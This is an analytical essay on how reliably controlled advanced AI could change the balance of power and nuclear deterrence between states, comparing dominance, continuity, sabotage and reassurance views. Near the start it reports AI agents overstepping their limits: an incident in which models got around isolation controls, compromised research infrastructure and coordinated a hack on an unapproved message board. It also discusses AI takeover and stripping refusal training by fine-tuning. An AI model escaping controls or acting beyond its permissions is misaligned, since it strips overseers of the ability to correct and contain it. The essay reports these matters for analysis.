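# How reliably controlled advanced AI could change the balance of power and deterrence between states

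## What reliable control of AI settles and what it leaves open

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the balance of power, which is the distribution of military and economic capability among states. Scholars of international relations have so far written mostly about narrow AI, which works in a single domain. Attention is now moving to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all of them. A few writers think AGI has already arrived, but superintelligence is still hypothetical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the prospect of superintelligence alarms people who study war because the first state to reach it might outgrow its rivals or find a way around their weapons,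 and the rivals might anticipate this. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. American politicians and executives already speak of a race, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing.

Much of the public argument about dangerous AI concerns systems that escape human control. The danger between states is easier to see if we assume that problem is solved and all advanced AI is controllable, meaning that it reliably does what its operators intend and nothing they have forbidden. An operator is the state, agency or firm whose instructions the system follows. What would one government still have to fear from another government's AI?

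Nobody has achieved control on this scale, so it remains an assumption. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the incident showed that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident on OpenAI's premises. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved.

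### Three things that "safe" can mean

People who call an AI system safe may mean that it obeys its operator, that its operator wants nothing terrible, or that the resulting distribution of power is stable, so that no state has good reason to attack or to arm in a hurry. Reliable control ensures obedience but doesn't change the operator's aims, and it could either increase or reduce stability.

That obedience and benign aims come apart is obvious enough: a missile that flies exactly where someone points it is a well-controlled missile. Stability is the harder case. Imagine a government with obedient AI and no wish to harm anyone. Its rival still has to guess at its intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, argue that other states may take extreme action against a country whose AI merely looks like a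 mortal threat, even if the capability they fear is technically out of reach. They add that intentions move. Officials leave office, or change their minds once overwhelming power comes within reach, and a sincere promise made today is weak evidence of what a much stronger state will want later. (Political scientists call a state's inability to bind its stronger future self a commitment problem.)

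Conversely, the balance could hold even if governments had bad aims. Two hostile governments could leave each other alone for decades if each were certain that attacking the other would bring about its own ruin.

Better control might make rivals more afraid of each other's AI, but it could also help calm relations between them, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Generals have less reason to fear an enemy's AI if they expect it to malfunction at the decisive moment. However, Rendall and colleagues write that AGI could also help monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception, and perhaps give governments new ways to make binding commitments. Those uses need AI that people can rely on, so better control would help there too.

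The same three authors name three dangers in a race to AGI: a state may lose the race to a rival, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. Perfect control would remove only the third. That matters a great deal, because loss of control is the danger that could end in human extinction. But the other two, which are familiar from earlier arms races, would remain.

### Why better obedience makes a better instrument

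Obedience arguably makes an operator's bad aims easier to carry out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from two claims. If AGI is misaligned, so that its goals differ from those its designers meant to give it, it may take power from humanity. If AGI is aligned, it pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, and they may use it to dominate everyone else. Domination takes a long plan, and nobody can carry one out with a tool that starts pursuing its own goals halfway through. Deliberate misuse on the largest scale therefore seems to need a good measure of alignment.

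The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whom the system is aligned with, a group they call A. People outside A are in danger because the system gives their interests no weight. If A included every being with a moral claim, the argument from the definition would fail. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a would-be dictator to use, or it might pose risks of both takeover and misuse. They conclude that there is a tradeoff between the two risks rather than a strict dilemma, and that researchers have to determine its size empirically.

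Reliable control of AI does little to settle disputes between states over what counts as misuse. A defence ministry buys an AI system to serve its own government, not its rivals, and those rivals might well see a deployment as misuse even if the ministry would call it successful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system has static alignment if its goals match the operator's current goals, whatever the operator may want later, and dynamic alignment if its goals change with the operator's. Controllable AI, as assumed here, is dynamically aligned with a single operator. They associate dynamic alignment with the higher risk of misuse because the operator can revise a scheme as it unfolds and the system will follow the revision.

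The paper examines whether the tradeoff appears in techniques that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI works similarly, but a language model supplies the feedback. Representation engineering changes the model's internal activations directly. Each technique gives whoever applies it more precise control over the system's behaviour, and each works just as well for a malicious user. The researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems" as well as good ones. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can do this, including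 the designers, a thief, or a government that either coerces the designers or commissions the system itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might well succeed, because it would be much cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. But an operator would not control such a system when that operator tried to misuse it. Many safety researchers instead want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside. A corrigible system accepts bad corrections as readily as good ones. If control is complete, the only restraints on the system are the ones its operator chooses to keep.

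The paper acknowledges most of its argument's limits. It examines a handful of techniques in a young field and calls the matter "necessarily speculative". It does not recommend giving up on alignment, since reducing one risk may be worth increasing the other. It also identifies measures that would probably reduce both risks, such as easing competitive races between firms or states and requiring outside assessments before a system goes into use.

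Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AGI powerful enough to dominate all of humanity, which also limits how far their argument applies to states. A government whose rival has nuclear weapons and its own advanced AI may not have an AGI that powerful. How much an obedient AI adds to a state's power depends on how other states can respond, and strategists have spent eighty years developing a vocabulary for describing those responses.

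### The balance of power and what keeps it stable

The Soviet Union's first atomic test sharply changed the balance of power by ending the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, recalls the episode in an essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence, and doubts that states will have a comparable way to detect a rival's superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that governments can count planes and missiles but have no good way to count AI. Two sides may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both may go into a war expecting to win.

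Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear weapons made deterrence central to military thought. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, but from then on it must be to avert them.

Deterrence between nuclear-armed states rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker could destroy every airfield and missile silo in a country and still face the submarines it had failed to find. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them, and it can be carried out with conventional weapons. According to the Modern War Institute, South Korea quietly follows a conventional counterforce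 strategy towards the North, and Chinese analysts have discussed using large numbers of underwater drones to track or attack American missile submarines. If AI made such strikes dependable, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter an attack.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build arms. A situation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

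Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first. It fails when a government believes that its weapons or its chain of command will not survive a first strike, and so is tempted to fire early or to let a machine fire for it. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Arms race stability concerns the incentive to build up arms. Missile defence can undermine it when one side builds interceptors and the other, fearing that its retaliation will no longer get through, builds more missiles or more unusual weapons. The Modern War Institute attributes Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing, partly to fears about the credibility of Russia's deterrent.

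AI could push the two parts of stability in opposite directions. If both sides used it to produce large numbers of decoys, forged satellite images and false signals, neither government would know how many of the other's weapons it could find. The Modern War Institute suggests that this uncertainty might drive arms racing and more aggressive spying but also weaken the temptation to strike first, presumably because no attacker could count on success.

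States that do attack first may have either of two motives, which people often confuse. In a pre-emptive attack, a government strikes because it believes that an enemy strike is imminent. For example, it sees on satellite images that a rival is preparing to launch missiles, and it fires before they leave the ground. In a preventive attack, a government strikes now because it expects to be weaker later, though the rival may have no plan to attack. For example, it bombs a rival's data centres because they are training an AI that could leave the government helpless in five years.

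The distinction matters for AI because the remedies differ. Well-hidden weapons and more time to decide reduce the pressure to pre-empt, but do less to reassure a state that expects to decline. In Rendall and colleagues' view, fear of a disarming strike, even a groundless fear, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, while an expected shift in power could give them a motive for preventive war. They have doubts that governments would act on that motive, partly because officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

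### Four views of the danger

Writers who share this vocabulary still disagree about how much obedient AI would change. In essays published in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely for a lead in AI and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. His advice rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, also expects continuity, because countries took decades to absorb inventions such as electricity.

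In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the prospect of dominance seriously. They want rivals to deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Patell and Guest consider dominance uncertain and the fear of it dangerous in its own right. They propose restraint, in which a leading state shows its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. These views partly overlap, since someone confident that nuclear deterrence will survive can still favour reassurance in case the rival government is less confident.

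| View | Can AI overturn the balance of power? | What should states do? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes. A large enough lead could let one state overpower the rest, including nuclear-armed rivals. | Reach advanced AI first, keep the lead and set the rules from strength. |
| Continuity | Probably not. Rivals could still retaliate, and states take years to put a new technology to use. | Keep nuclear forces able to survive an attack, and spread AI through the economy and armed forces. |
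| Deterrence by sabotage | Yes, if rivals allow one state to complete its bid. | Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. |
| Reassurance and resilience | Uncertain, but rivals who believe that it can may attack. | Commit credibly not to threaten rivals' survival, and make one's own society harder to cripple. |

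## The view that a lead in AI could bring one state dominance

The first of the four views is that a large enough lead in AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who argue that whoever builds superintelligence first, whether a government or a private group, might be able to take over the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from dominance that overturns it.

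The reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the engineers who build them, each generation helps to build a better one, and the cycle may run faster each time. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion.
2. A small lead therefore grows. The state whose AI enters this cycle first pulls further ahead, because its automated researchers multiply and improve before its rivals have any.
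3. The leader turns its lead into weapons, industrial production and intelligence about its enemies before the others catch up.
4. The others lose the means to resist. In the strongest version they lose even their nuclear deterrent.

If all four hold, the leader could also stop anyone else from building superintelligence, which would make its advantage last. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945, but it did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb and lost the monopoly four years later.

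### How a short lead could become a long one

According to Rendall and colleagues, AI might speed up its own development by improving algorithms, software and chips, and by increasing the capacity to manufacture chips. Software is probably the fastest of these routes, since a developer can copy a new program in minutes but needs years to build a chip factory. Better AI also attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These forecasts are opinions, and some philosophers,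 such as David Thorstad, reject the whole hypothesis.

The second premise requires growth to speed up, as the first premise predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries follow the same path and one is six months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader will always be 64 times as capable. The ratio stays constant in both cases because the doubling time does, and it increases only if the doubling time gets shorter.

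The follower must also be unable to copy the leader. Aschenbrenner recognized this, and thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI research, goes further and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is true and remains so, this second premise is doubtful, because China may be able to copy American advances as fast as they are made.

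Aschenbrenner bases the third premise on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a state two or three years ahead of its rivals would have a lead about that large. He thinks even one year might be enough.

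He also expects AI to transform production. Once robots can do physical work, robot factories could build more robot factories, and he thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade. A rival that started at the same size and grew at 3 per cent would end up with about a tenth of the leader's output. The leader could then win by sheer quantity, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

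In a faster version of the argument, a lead of a few months is enough, because it might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that is substantially superhuman. The first superintelligent systems might then disable a rival's armed forces by hacking them before any new factory opened. This version doesn't depend on slow industrial production, but it assumes that intelligence alone can achieve much more. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how far "frictions" would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike technology and that a billion superintelligent scientists would accomplish a great deal.

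### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI might produce what they call superweapons, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. At the lower level, subnuclear dominance, a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. One of their examples is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The victim would lose electricity, communications and perhaps much of its ability to fight a conventional war, but it could still retaliate with its missile submarines. The attacker would therefore have to stop short of threatening the victim's existence.

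A state with a strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. For example, it might make the ocean "transparent", using new sensors and analysis to locate every missile submarine, or build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever an adversary fires back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, so a rival that found a way to counter one superweapon might soon face another.

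Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed state. Subnuclear dominance might still be enough to win a war over an island or dictate terms of trade, and it would alarm the losing side. The two could also be hard to tell apart during a crisis, because a government whose power grid has just failed may not know whether its nuclear command system will be next.

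### Which premises need superintelligence

The first premise requires only AI that can do the work of a good AI researcher, and the process is then supposed to produce superintelligence. The second premise requires feedback strong enough for the leader to advance faster than rivals can catch up by stealing or copying its work.

The third could hold for ordinary AI if the lead lasted long enough. A country that used good but unremarkable AI throughout its armed forces twenty years before its rivals might end up as far ahead as the coalition was in 1991. But twenty years is plenty of time for rivals to notice and respond. Superintelligence matters because it might produce the same lead in two or three years.

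Whether the fourth premise needs superintelligence depends on the rival. The Gulf War is evidence of what a technological lead can do to an army, but it is very weak evidence about deterrence because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A long lead in ordinary AI might leave a non-nuclear state helpless, and it might give the leader subnuclear dominance over a nuclear-armed one. A strategic monopoly probably requires superintelligence, or at least some breakthrough that nobody can describe yet.

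The argument's weakest premise is that the leading state could disarm a nuclear power. The earlier premises matter even if they are only partly true, since a smaller lead still produces some military advantage. Disarming a nuclear power leaves much less room for error, because even one surviving missile submarine could retaliate, and the leader would need to be confident of success before it tried. Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence could do this, but he supports the claim with a list of possible inventions, such as swarms of tiny drones that find and sabotage nuclear forces, and with an appeal to technologies no one can yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good reason not to rule the possibility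 out, but it doesn't show that disarmament is likely.

### The case for getting there first

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its democratic allies must reach superintelligence first, with time to spare. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order, whereas a perfectly obedient robot army would never join a coup or a popular revolt. Reliable control of AI makes this worry more serious because it removes the disobedience that a tyrant's opponents have often depended on.

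He has a second reason, which is that superintelligence could produce terrible new weapons that spread to terrorists and small states. A leading democracy could limit their spread by sharing the peaceful benefits of AI with countries that accepted its rules, much as the United States did with nuclear technology. He doubts that a treaty between equals would survive, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. (His third reason is that a long lead leaves time to pause and make AI systems safe. This falls away if we assume that control is already reliable.)

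Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal in 2024. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, his "entente" of allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a coalition with much stronger armed forces.

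People who accept this reasoning need not oppose safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that the more powerful one expects AI to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But it argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Rendall and colleagues observe that, in recommending this policy, Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it at an acceptable cost. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner relies on the error correction and competition that democracies allow, but a monopoly on overwhelming force would strain those institutions.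 Other critics argue that racing is self-defeating. Hendrycks and colleagues, who share much of his view of the danger, expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeds.

### What American officials mean by winning

American officials often speak of AI in terms of dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to Transformer, the idea that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance was already popular in Washington under President Biden, and it helped to justify restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In June 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described China getting ahead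 as the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" that September.

They do not necessarily all have Bostrom's idea in mind. Transformer describes the Trump administration as divided over whether AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who was the president's chief AI adviser until March 2026, defined winning as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* likewise promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem". Those rewards could be substantial, but dominating a market does not necessarily give a country the ability to disarm other states.

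The government's vocabulary makes this harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. The order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So when Jay Clayton, who leads the new White House Super Intelligence Force, said that its purpose was to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" (The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*), he could have meant any AI, including chatbots. Clayton did tell CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capabilities in AI and that the United States needed to stay ahead of them (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*), but a government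 could want that for ordinary reasons of security.

Whether winning in AI means permanent dominance or market share affects policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, which are used for advanced AI, to China. Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Selling chips to the main rival is hard to defend if a small lead in AI could grow into permanent dominance, but it helps the US win if the goal is market share. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress had plateaued. The claim about a plateau now looks wrong. The claim that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being close is also a little too strong, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect chips to determine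 how much automated labour a country can run, which would make them valuable even without superintelligence.

### Whether China is in the same race

Chinese official texts describe a different purpose for AI. China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030, which did much to start American fears of a race. But according to Transformer, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI, but in cautious terms. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In a July 2026 speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',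 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi Jinping said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Governments don't announce everything they intend, so how they use their money and chips is better evidence. Transformer considers central control of a country's computing power necessary for any serious state programme to build AGI at scale, and it finds no concerted effort by Beijing to establish such control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long treated AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals about five years ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing, but towards efficiency, widespread adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Part of the reason is that they have fewer advanced chips.

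The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, which is some evidence against the sceptical view that China isn't racing. That view also rests on fewer independent sources than it might seem to. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh when they doubt that China is racing. Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would start racing once AI's revenues and its automation of software engineering became impossible to ignore. He never claimed that it was already racing in 2024. The official texts of 2026 don't yet support his prediction, though a government that had changed its mind might not say so in a published plan.

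If Beijing's aims are different, the United States has less reason to hurry, but the four premises could still be true. If they are, a state that spent these years putting AI into factories and hospitals would be at the mercy of another state that built superintelligence first. Chinese leaders could reach the same conclusion from reading American policy. Transformer reports that around the time the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

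## The view that nuclear weapons and slow adoption preserve the balance

A China that lost the race to superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons. James Fearon thinks this would leave the winner with much less power over China than proponents of the dominance view expect. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Other writers expect continuity because countries take a long time to put a new technology to use. A lead in inventing AI would therefore turn into power only slowly.

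### Why a much richer state still could not invade

Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the enemy's population. A state with nuclear weapons is therefore dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones, tanks or AI may be.

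Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. He thinks North Korea is now quite secure against invasion without any such ally. The enormous American advantage in warheads and soldiers also hasn't given Washington any noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may not fully explain North Korea's security, however, because it can also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, and it had gone half a century without being invaded before its first nuclear test in 2006.

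Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, defend a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. This counts against Aschenbrenner's argument from explosive growth, since even a tenfold lead in output would be far smaller than the lead that has failed to sway North Korea.

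Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing the conventional war can keep bidding, so the result depends at least as much on who cares more about the stakes as on who has the better army. Winter-Levy calls this the "balance of nerves". This balance doesn't guarantee peace, since two governments that care intensely about Taiwan, for example, might both bid too high.

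AI could let an attacker escape the auction by disarming its rival first or blocking the retaliation. Fearon thinks neither is likely against a state that hides its submarines and launchers well and can deliver bombs by means other than missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could change that. If Pimpale is right, Fearon's argument fails even if his account of deterrence is sound.

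Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. He likens it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If people can assume that AI will do anything physics permits, they can answer each proposed defence with a new invention. But on that assumption, he argues, racing for superintelligence would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere. This is a good reply to people who invoke unlimited AI to justify an American race, though it doesn't establish what AI's real limits are. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, and he isn't sure what anyone could do about that.

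### What a nuclear arsenal protects

A nuclear-armed state can protect an interest with nuclear threats only if other states believe it would risk its own cities to defend that interest. These interests include its core territory and the survival of the state and its government. The attacker's method makes little difference, because a government that expected a blockade or a cyberattack to bring it down could threaten nuclear retaliation just as it could against an invading army.

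Nuclear threats are less effective at protecting marginal territory, and less effective still at protecting distant partners. Fearon allows that a state with better AI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, depending on which side cared more about it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They also doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The United States has promised to protect formal allies such as Japan, but keeping that promise could mean risking a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo.

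Nuclear deterrence does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Fearon mentions Nagorno-Karabakh, the Armenian-populated region that Azerbaijan conquered partly because it was quick to exploit drones. A state that was quick to exploit AI could take territory elsewhere in the same way. Nuclear weapons also don't protect markets or diplomatic influence, since nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over lost customers.

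Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose the ability to police the world but could still defend its own territory. They think the winner might start more proxy wars, because the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win them. That could make war more common without making all-out nuclear war much more likely. In this view, the balance would be preserved mostly for the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

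### Whether dominance needs an invasion

The main objection is that the leader in AI could dominate a nuclear power without invading it. It could take its rival's customers, allies and influence one at a time, while staying below the level at which nuclear retaliation would be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of subnuclear dominance.

Winter-Levy accepts in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI may let states compete in ways that bypass nuclear weapons. But he says that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a very mixed record, "to put it very generously", of coercing nuclear-armed states. Fearon adds that if the demand is serious enough, the victim can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war.

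Because of that proviso, the reply works better against one large demand than against a series of small ones. A government might lose a trading partner one year and a military base the next without either loss being worth a nuclear crisis. The Soviet Union lost its Eastern European allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The causes were largely domestic, so the Soviet case is weak evidence that a rival could cause such a collapse at will. But it shows that a nuclear arsenal can't protect a great power's position, or even the state itself, from every kind of decline.

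The objection therefore succeeds against the view that nuclear weapons would preserve the balance of power. It gives less support to the claim that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a weakened rival that could still destroy the leading state's cities could refuse to disarm or replace its government.

Subversion is harder to deter with nuclear weapons, because a government can't easily retaliate when it can't identify the source. Fearon expects AI to help states and small groups spread distrust, and this and terrorists with biological weapons worry him more than great powers' superweapons. He considers it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade most of a population of whatever its operator wanted. If he is wrong about that, an operator might be able to change a rival government without facing nuclear retaliation.

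### How great powers rise by spreading inventions

The argument from slow adoption draws most heavily on Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding writes about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and work well in combination with other inventions. He thinks that diffusion, the spread of a technology into productive use across an economy, matters more to a country's rise than dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. Many scholars had argued that such dominance was how countries rose.

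He illustrates this with the United States, which overtook Britain as the leading economy between 1870 and 1914. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding says that America was then far from the frontier of scientific research, and that Britain and Germany were ahead in chemistry. America's advantage was in adopting new machine tools, which could cut and shape wood and metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Workers could assemble machines from these parts without filing each one to fit, and owners could repair the machines by ordering replacements. Manufacturers could use similar tools to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles, so what one industry learned was useful to the next. Productivity rose in many industries at once, while Germany's strength in chemistry did less for the rest of its economy.

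Doing this takes many competent engineers, most of whom will never invent anything important. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". It included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in Britain's industrial revolution, and ordinary computer science degrees in the computer age. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says Britain's rise also fits the theory. He attributes its lead to the slow spread of machinery and ironworking through the whole economy, rather than to cotton textiles, the spectacular new industry.

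*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the theory's weaknesses in a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. One of Ding's cases is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s but failed to overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. David Kang's simpler explanation is that Japan had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan's economy still reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, so the challenge was real. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory gives no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. There have also been only a few industrial revolutions to test the theory on, and AI could differ from all of them.

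Under Ding's theory, the balance of power can shift, as it did when America overtook Britain, but such shifts take decades and depend on how widely a country uses a technology. Inventing the technology six months before anyone else is therefore worth little by itself. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to develop the skills that AI requires. Even if he is right, a slow shift would give China time to copy American technology, train its own engineers and change its defences.

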